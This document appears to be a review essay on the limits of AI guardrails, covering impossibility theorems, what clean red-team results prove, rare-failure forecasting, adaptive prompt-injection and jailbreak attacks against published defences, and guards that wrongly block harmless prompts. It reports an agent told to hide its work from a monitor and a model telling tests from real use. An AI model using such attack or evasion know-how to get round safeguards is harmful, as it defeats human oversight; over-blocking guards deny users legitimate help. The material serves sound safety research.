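Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". The theorems support only the narrower claim that no method of building fast external filters works for every possible model. This should worry a customer who buys a model from an untrusted supplier and cannot inspect it, because the supplier could have built in a hidden channel. It gives much less reason for concern when a developer filters a model it trained itself.

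The researchers defend their approach by pointing out that flaws which looked artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by exploiting a weakness that had seemed to matter only in theory. This is a good reason to take contrived examples seriously, but a developer cannot infer from it whether a particular filter is likely to fail.

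### The argument from Gödel

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) of NIST makes the most sweeping claim, that every set of guardrails will let some harmful prompts through, whatever the design of the AI system. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that if a set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic is consistent and a machine can check the proofs, some true statements of arithmetic can't be proved with those rules.

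Vassilev uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version, which concerns the length of computer programs. Given a large number *n*, the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n*" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each prints at most one prompt.

Suppose that a checker could confirm a proof of the statement for at least one prompt. A programmer could then write a program that tries all prompts and proofs in order until the checker accepts one, and then prints that prompt. The only part of this program that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. For a large enough *n*, the program is therefore shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that, according to the confirmed statement, no program of that length can print. This is a contradiction,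 so the checker cannot confirm the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

Chaitin's reasoning is sound, but it does not lead to Vassilev's conclusion. The unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to print a prompt, while a guard has to determine whether the policy forbids the prompt. If a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", a guard that scans for the word catches them all, even though for infinitely many of them the checker cannot confirm how long a program must be to print them.

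A further difficulty is that the proof's search program goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes that a program can list them. If it can, a filter can recognise any forbidden prompt by running the list until that prompt appears. The filter might never be able to clear a permitted prompt, but it would eventually catch every forbidden one, which is the opposite of what Vassilev sets out to show.

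Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. In one case of that proof, short programs can print all the forbidden prompts, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev takes the checker's failure to confirm this statement as showing that the theorem holds, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot confirm. The length limit also makes the number of prompts finite, so a table listing the verdict for each prompt would be an exact filter, though it would be impractically large.

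The paper's practical advice is to keep looking for new attacks and to update the rules when one is found. This is sensible, and the long record of successful attacks that Vassilev cites is enough to support it without Gödel's theorem.

### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. They give every prompt a score for how far the model's response departs from safe behaviour, and count a prompt as safe if its score is below a fixed limit. They prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

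- It is continuous, so that nearly identical prompts lead to nearly identical rewrites.
- It preserves usefulness by leaving every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that every prompt is safe after rewriting.

In a simple case, prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1, each point's position is its score, and the safety limit is 0.5. The wrapper must leave every point below 0.5 unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous and points arbitrarily close to 0.5 do not move, the point at 0.5 cannot move either. Its score therefore remains exactly 0.5, which is not below the limit. Bhatt and colleagues proved this for much more general spaces and verified their proofs with Lean, a program that checks mathematics.

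The proof is correct, but it assumes that prompts form a "connected" space, meaning one that is all in one piece, like a line. Text prompts are separate strings, with nothing between two sentences that differ by one letter, so they do not form such a space. Continuity then imposes no restriction, because no prompt has others arbitrarily close to it. Bhatt and colleagues themselves give the simplest counterexample, in which there are only two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. A wrapper that replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one has all three properties. The same method works for any collection of separate prompts, provided that the wrapper can identify the unsafe ones.

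Bhatt and colleagues try to bridge this gap by noting that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of measured scores. The theorem then applies to that surface, but the failure it guarantees may lie between the measured points and not correspond to any text a user could type.

They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which avoids the problem of continuity. In this version, a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. As the researchers acknowledge, such a wrapper is meant to replace attacks with harmless prompts, so this is hardly a defect. But a developer should log prompts before the wrapper rewrites them, because afterwards an attack may look the same as an innocent request.

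Even where the main theorem applies, it guarantees only a failure exactly at the limit. A developer can make that failure harmless by setting the limit low enough. A stronger theorem guarantees a whole region of unsafe prompts, but only if the score rises steeply compared with how far the wrapper can lower it.

The researchers tested the stronger theorem on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, by sorting prompts into a grid according to how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority. The grid had 82 filled cells, 66 of them unsafe. The basic test used a defence that changed nothing, so all 66 remained unsafe. With a simulated continuous wrapper, the theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe. They did, and 65 others were also unsafe. Simulated wrappers that could move prompts in jumps did much better, and one that could jump up to eight grid steps left no unsafe cells.

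Most guards either pass a prompt or refuse it, so their behaviour changes in jumps rather than smoothly. Bhatt and colleagues list blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters and safety training among the defences their theorems do not cover. Yet their introduction gives input classifiers as an example of the structure they study, and their subtitle is about why wrappers against prompt injection fail. The theorem explains that failure only for wrappers that smoothly rewrite prompts.

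### From possible failures to likely ones

None of these theorems establishes how often a guard fails, the resources an attack requires or the likelihood of harm. A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes may make them only on strings that no model ever produces. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy, any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. Such a guard can allow a finite list of the most common permitted outputs and block everything else. The list might be impossibly long, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm could compile it for every pattern of use. But because such a list exists, undecidability alone does not force the average error above any particular level.

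Pérez-Acle measured how often difficult cases arise by chance, using 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent performed a forbidden action. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, while tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Random programs rarely delay their harmful actions for long, but an attacker can write a program that does.

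A time limit removes the undecidability, because a guard can run each program in a sandbox until the limit and observe the result. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. In a test of eight checkers, each against programs written to defeat it, only the one that used the full time was right. Faster checkers must sometimes make mistakes or give no answer. The verifier for eBPF, a system for running small add-on programs inside an operating system's core, rejects any program that it cannot prove safe, including some harmless ones.

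A developer also can't judge the risk from deliberate attackers by a guard's average error rate. Amer and colleagues show that if a share α of uses are hostile, a hostile user succeeds with probability σ, and each success does at least λ of damage, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however accurate the guard is on average. If one use in 100,000 is hostile, one attack in ten succeeds and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is at least $1 per use. The theorems don't provide values for α, σ or λ, and researchers have to estimate σ through experiments with attackers who adapt to the guard.

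Ray shows that even accurate error rates from recordings of unmonitored agents may not predict how a monitored agent will behave, because the agent may try something else when the monitor blocks an action.

Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule against outputs with a certain meaning or effect specify an acceptable error rate for a given pattern of use and kind of attacker. The European recital on abusive imagery allows this because it does not demand perfect prevention. If a rule must hold without exception, rule-makers can write it in terms a machine can check, such as a daily spending cap or a list of actions that an agent may never take.

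## What a clean test result says about rare failures

A rule that allows a safeguard some error rate is useful only if someone can check that rate. Checking is hardest when red-teamers find no failures, because a perfect system and one that fails too rarely for their test to catch would produce the same clean result. Even so, the number of clean tests limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be.

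### The rule of three

Suppose that every test has the same unknown probability *p* of producing a failure, and that the tests are independent, so the result of one does not change the chances in the next. A single test comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* tests all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value not ruled out satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*.

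Medical researchers use the rule of three to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has suffered it. By the same rule, after 3,000 clean tests the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 failures over 10 million conversations. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10 million conversations would take about 30 million clean tests.

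Published test sets are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight, the largest with 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. A model that fails 0.1 per cent of the time would pass all 520 in 59 per cent of runs.

Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that such tests are close to worthless. A clean run on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5 per cent of the time as from one that fails 1 per cent of the time, which is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent. The test is therefore informative about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. The true rates at which models help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are largely unknown.

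### Repeated attempts

The same reasoning gives an attacker's chances. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* = 0.001, an attacker has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and about a 63 per cent chance in a thousand. So anyone who can automate a thousand tries has better than even odds of exploiting a weakness that 3,000 clean tests can barely rule out.

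In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repetition alone. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it produced harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it picked words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, and answered each request 10,000 times, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

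Another model judged the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly labelled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, its errors alone would produce a "success" on 63 per cent of requests when each request was answered 10,000 times. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that this judge made such errors less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

Putting an average success rate into the formula can exaggerate the danger when some requests are harder than others. Suppose that attacks succeed on 0.1 per cent of tries on average. If every request has that chance, a thousand tries at each will succeed at least once on about 63 per cent of requests. If one request in a thousand always succeeds and the rest never do, a thousand tries at each will still succeed on only 0.1 per cent of requests.

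Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by estimating how the chance of success varies between requests. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

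### Why both sums flatter the defender

The limit of 3/*n* applies only to the population of prompts from which the testers drew their sample. Attackers look for the inputs most likely to work rather than drawing at random from that population, and those inputs may be of a kind the testers never tried. As Kaur points out, a clean result places no limit on the failure rate for a different population unless someone can show how the two populations are related. For ordinary users, the limit can overstate the risk, because red-teamers usually choose harder prompts than most people send.

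Rewording a request without changing its meaning can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each request 25 times in this way. For one request to the model Phi-4, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. An attacker can try many wordings and keep the most effective one, so the highest chance matters more than the average.

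Tests are also rarely independent, because testers often write many variations of one prompt. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 0.34 per cent, or 34,000 failures in 10 million conversations. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert as one trial if each message is based on the reply to the last.

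Attackers' attempts also depend on one another. Someone who keeps repeating a hopeless method will succeed less often than the formula predicts, while someone who learns from each refusal will succeed more often.

Attackers can also share what they find. If a hundred people make ten tries each at *p* = 0.001, each person has about a 1 per cent chance of success, but there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If that person posts the method online, the other 99 may need only one more try each. Until the developer fixes the weakness, the original value of *p* no longer predicts how often attempts will succeed.

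Test conditions can differ from real use in ways that the model may detect. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of transcripts from real conversations.

### Forecasting from near misses

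Counting failures doesn't show how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer. If none of the 1,000 prompts in a test produces one, a prompt may still have had a 20 per cent chance of doing so, or none may have had more than a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast how a model will respond to many more prompts.

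For each prompt, the researchers measure the probability *p* that the model gives a particular harmful answer. They convert it into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises from about −2.6 for a chance of one in a million to 0.4 for a chance of one in two. They then plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study events such as record floods, predicts that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it, so 1,000 test prompts can give a forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000.

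Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 questions on dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested four Anthropic models, now several generations old. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. Some misses were much larger, which brought the average error on a logarithmic scale to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

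Most of these tests used one fixed sentence as the harmful answer, because a computer can calculate its probability without generating any replies. A smaller experiment counted the real replies that contained a key term. In cases where no prompt in the sample worked more than half the time but the worst prompt in the larger set did, the forecast gave the right warning 75 per cent of the time.

The method assumes that later prompts come from the same population as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

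A clean test result can mislead when the test happens to miss a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built an experiment to show this, in which specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. If a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no method can forecast the rare failures from the common prompts alone. The researchers therefore retrained the models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but they tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

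Other work from 2026 reduces the computation needed to measure rare probabilities. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the altered one. Their method matched brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift computation towards the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in failure. Both methods use the model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply them to a closed model without the developer's help.

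Williams and colleagues at OpenAI try to make tests more like ordinary use. They take real ChatGPT conversations, remove the last reply and have an unreleased model write a new one. Their forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, though one forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. Old conversations also contain only the attacks that people had already tried.

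After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 samples of its real traffic and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.0004 per cent. Their own limit was higher, at 0.003 per cent, because they assumed that their search would reliably detect a problem only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds of problem.

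### What a red-team report must state

Skilled testers can learn more from a few trials than from running thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed test set would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To obtain real figures, testers would have to try their methods on models whose weaknesses they already know, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report such results.

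Kaur's proposed template for reporting a clean result has 22 fields, but none specifically for the testers' skill, their access or their reason for stopping. A reader needs at least five facts to interpret the result:

- The number of attempts, with the unit and the definition of a failure. Anthropic's card for Claude 2 reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each, so readers could not work out what share of responses failed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates set unlike quantities side by side.
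- The budget in time, money and computing power. A reader can then judge whether a likely attacker could afford more, and some testers go further and report what a successful jailbreak cost them.
- The testers' skill, including their experience with similar systems and, ideally, how often they succeed against a model with a known weakness.
- Their access, including which version of the model they attacked, which safeguards were active, and whether they could make unlimited attempts without losing their accounts.
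- The stopping rule, meaning how the testers decided when to finish, and the results of any earlier rounds. Suppose that a model fails 0.1 per cent of the time and a developer keeps testing it with fresh sets of 520 prompts until one set comes out clean. The developer has a 93 per cent chance of getting a clean result within three rounds without changing the model at all.

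## Experiments that pit defences against adapting attackers

Real attackers are not limited to the prompts in a test set, so several research groups have tested defences against attackers who learn from each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences this way. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never worked, but the new attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

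### The lesson from image classifiers

Similar failures had already occurred in image recognition. In the early 2010s researchers found that they could make a program misidentify a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Others published defences, many of which soon failed. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting altered pictures. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) showed that 13 more recent defences were vulnerable to attacks tailored to them.

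Many of these defences looked strong because their designers tested them only with standard attack programs. These programs calculate which small changes to a picture push the classifier towards a mistake. Some defences disrupted the calculation without removing the mistakes, so an attacker who calculated the changes another way could still cause them. Training the classifier on attacks helped more when researchers kept generating new ones as it improved, but it protected only against the kinds of attack they generated.

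Nasr and colleagues argue that designers of language model defences have forgotten this lesson. Many reuse lists of prompts that defeated earlier models. Tuning a defence on such a list may teach it to recognise those prompts and little else. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker who adapts can also learn where the defence fails.

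### Twelve defences under attack

The researchers, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, chose defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences change the text that the model receives. Spotlighting marks off the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to block harmful requests.
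- Training defences adjust the model itself, using examples of attacks. The three in the study were Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Filters are trained guards that look for signs of an attack. The study covered Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, the material it read has probably caused them.

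The study distinguishes three kinds of attacker: those who know everything about the model, including its parameters, those who see its replies and the probabilities behind them, and those who see only its replies. The researchers searched for attacks with gradient calculations, reinforcement learning (training an attacking model by rewarding success), evolutionary search and human contestants. For each defence they chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

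Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles emails, bookings and messages while an attacker tries to make it do something else. The table shows the share of tasks on which attacks succeeded. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 Mini, except in the tests of MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. A dash means there is no AgentDojo result for that combination. The success rates of adaptive attacks against RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel come from other benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable with the rest.

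| Defence | Kind | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| RPO | Prompting | — | 98% | — |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | — | 100% | — |
| StruQ | Training | — | 100% | — |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | — |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% |
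| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | — | 100% | — |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A designer who tested a new defence on that model using only the static attack could have reported a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. The adaptive attack succeeded on 75 per cent of tasks against the same undefended model.

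The human contest offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 participants. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know whether a defence was in place. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, at least one person beat the defence, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the search did better than the other two.

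Most individual submissions failed, even though the contestants collectively succeeded everywhere. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent also finished the user's task. MELON cut the success rate against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent of submissions, which made attacks much harder but not impossible. With Spotlighting in place, however, the success rate rose for four of the six models.

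### Objections to the experiment

One objection is that few real attackers have the computing power of a large AI company. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much computing power it takes to break them. Security researchers conventionally assume that an attacker knows the system's design and has ample resources. On this view, a defence is not secure if a cluster of chips can break it in a day.

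That reply is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but a developer also needs to know how many people could carry out the attack. The study's query counts are better evidence of that. When the evolutionary search succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. A company might notice that many strange requests from one account, but someone preparing a prompt injection can practise on their own copy of an agent before planting the text where a victim's agent will read it.

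In some tests, the attackers also had inside information. The search had access to a filter's confidence in its verdict, and the reinforcement-learning attacker had access to the method section of each defence's paper. This information helped but was not always necessary. Against MELON, on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded on 76 per cent of tasks without information about the defence and on 95 per cent with information about how it worked.

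A third objection is that companies combine defences, whereas the study mostly tested them one at a time. The researchers answer that adding more filters does not solve the underlying problem. They also placed the external defences around MetaSecAlign, which provides a limited test of this claim. Against MetaSecAlign alone, attacks succeeded on 96 per cent of tasks. Adding PIGuard reduced this to 64 per cent and Model Armor to 82 per cent, while Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching made no improvement. None of these combinations came close to stopping the attacks. The study did not test a complete commercial product in which staff also review logs and close accounts.

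Success on a benchmark also may not amount to harm. Many of the AgentDojo attacks only made an agent send a harmless email, and the same agent might still refuse to empty a bank account. Because the programs that judge jailbreaks make mistakes, Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. This confirmed that the attacks had not merely fooled the scoring program, but it did not show whether the answers would have been useful to a criminal.

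### Whether jailbreaking spoils the answers

A jailbroken model may give a poor answer because it has to process the jailbreak as well as the question. Researchers call this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". Earlier studies of older models put this loss anywhere from almost nothing to more than 90 per cent, depending on the attack. If the loss were always large, developers could worry less about jailbreaks that get through.

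In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of five Claude models made by Anthropic, where all four researchers work. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards, and tested them on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. The questions were harmless, so the models would have answered them without a jailbreak, and any drop in accuracy could be attributed to the jailbreak. The researchers tried each jailbreak with ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

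The loss is 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it). The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost only 7.7 per cent when set to reason for as long as it could. The table compares these two models.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
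| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Hazard-related biology (WMDP Bio) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology (VCT Text) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning problems (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Nearly two-thirds of the average loss for Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning problems. On the other four sets it lost about 3.5 per cent on average. Even when jailbroken, it did better on all five sets than the mid-range Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. This is partly because many of the jailbreaks disguise the question in code, which stronger models are better at reading. The jailbreaks tended to lower scores more on questions that require long reasoning than on those that test recall.

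An average over 28 jailbreaks can be misleading, because most of them no longer get past Anthropic's production guards and an attacker would use one that does. The researchers tested an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking against Constitutional Classifiers, the trained guards that protect Anthropic's stronger models. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack got past the guards 92 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on the harmless questions by only about 2 per cent.

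The loss was much larger when the model worked as an agent. In a preliminary test with nine jailbreaks, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40 per cent of its score on open-ended biology tasks. The researchers had asked the agent to keep its work in code so that a monitor could not read it, but it often lapsed into plain language. They treat the figure as provisional because a better-designed attack might reduce the score less.

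Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the jailbreak tax in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence supports this for question answering by the strongest Claude models. It is weaker for long practical projects such as making a weapon, which takes much more than answering multiple-choice questions correctly.

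### What stricter guards cost

Guards can also interfere with ordinary use. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of its ordinary tasks without a defence, but only 39 per cent with either Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard, the filter that resisted attacks best, therefore did so partly by making the agent much less useful.

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared 22 guards and guard settings on harmless prompts and attacks. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guards. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed cases and false alarms. On a set of only harmless prompts, a guard that lets through a share *a* of them scores 2*a*/(1 + *a*).

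| Guard | Harmless prompts that look harmful (PHTest) | Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Average delay on attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short instructions | 0.963 | 0.778 | 0.42 seconds |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 0.821 | 0.895 | 1.86 seconds |
| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.07 seconds |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.938 | 0.785 | 0.20 seconds |
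| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.843 | 0.05 seconds |

The two Gemini rows show the trade-off most clearly, because both use the same model. Asking it to reason step by step improved its score on jailbreaks but lowered it on harmless prompts. By the formula, the share of harmless prompts it blocked rose from about 7 to about 30 per cent. Azure's guard accepted every harmless prompt in this set but did very badly on the jailbreaks. Bedrock's guard did well on several kinds of attack but scored only 0.112 on a collection of ordinary prompts that assign the model a role, which implies it blocked about 94 per cent of them.

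Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that every gain in safety must reduce usefulness or speed. Their results support this when a developer tightens a given guard, but switching to a different guard can sometimes improve both safety and usefulness. GPT-4o with short instructions scored higher than Guardrails AI's product on both datasets in the table, though it took about three times as long. The attacks did not adapt to the guards, so the scores may overstate how well the guards work.

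### Later tests with stronger and weaker attackers

Other researchers have also found that adaptive attacks defeat published defences, though not always as often. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues had earlier bypassed all eight of the prompt-injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50 per cent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static and adaptive attacks on each defence of a small open-weight model. On average, the static attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8 per cent. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had done well against static attacks. That is a serious failure rate, but well below the rates Nasr and colleagues reported.

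Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that their best attack method succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time against the small model Qwen3-4B but only about 5 per cent against the stronger GPT-5. With four independent attempts, the rate against GPT-5 was 30 per cent. Attacks developed on small open-weight models did not carry over to GPT-5, so an attacker may need to practise on the intended target.

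How well a model resists attack depends partly on the strength of the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating AI agents search for prompt injections in 100 simulated scenarios. When three weaker Gemini models did the attacking, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted for 150 queries in all 100 scenarios. When Argon attacked itself, it resisted for 150 queries in 87 scenarios and for the full 320 in 66. The six other models tested resisted the full attack in 1 to 10 scenarios.

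The attacker in these scenarios tried to trigger an action unrelated to the user's request, usually a harmless one. A model might have refused a plainly harmful action. Kurakin and colleagues defend using harmless actions by arguing that an attacker can combine innocent-looking steps into a harmful result.

A defence can also appear to survive because the attack failed to work properly. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist prompt injection, tried to test the method with an attack program that learns from its successes. Against most models and defences the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this in the method's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

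### Defences that held up better

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had an adaptive attacker try to extract them. Used alone, each defence that relied on extra instructions or on screening the user's input failed after 39 to 277 rounds of ten attacks. These defences often leaked almost nothing for many rounds and then failed in a single round, so a shorter test would have made them look much safer. A simple program that blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, whether used alone or with the other defences.

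The filter's perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared in the reply in its original form, which is also what the filter checked for. An encoded secret could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The method also works only when the defender knows exactly which text to block, and most harmful answers have no fixed wording. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company whose testing tools the paper recommends.

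The same experiment provides evidence for combining defences. The defences other than the output filter had each failed when used alone. When they were used together without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted minor details, but none extracted a secret in its original form.

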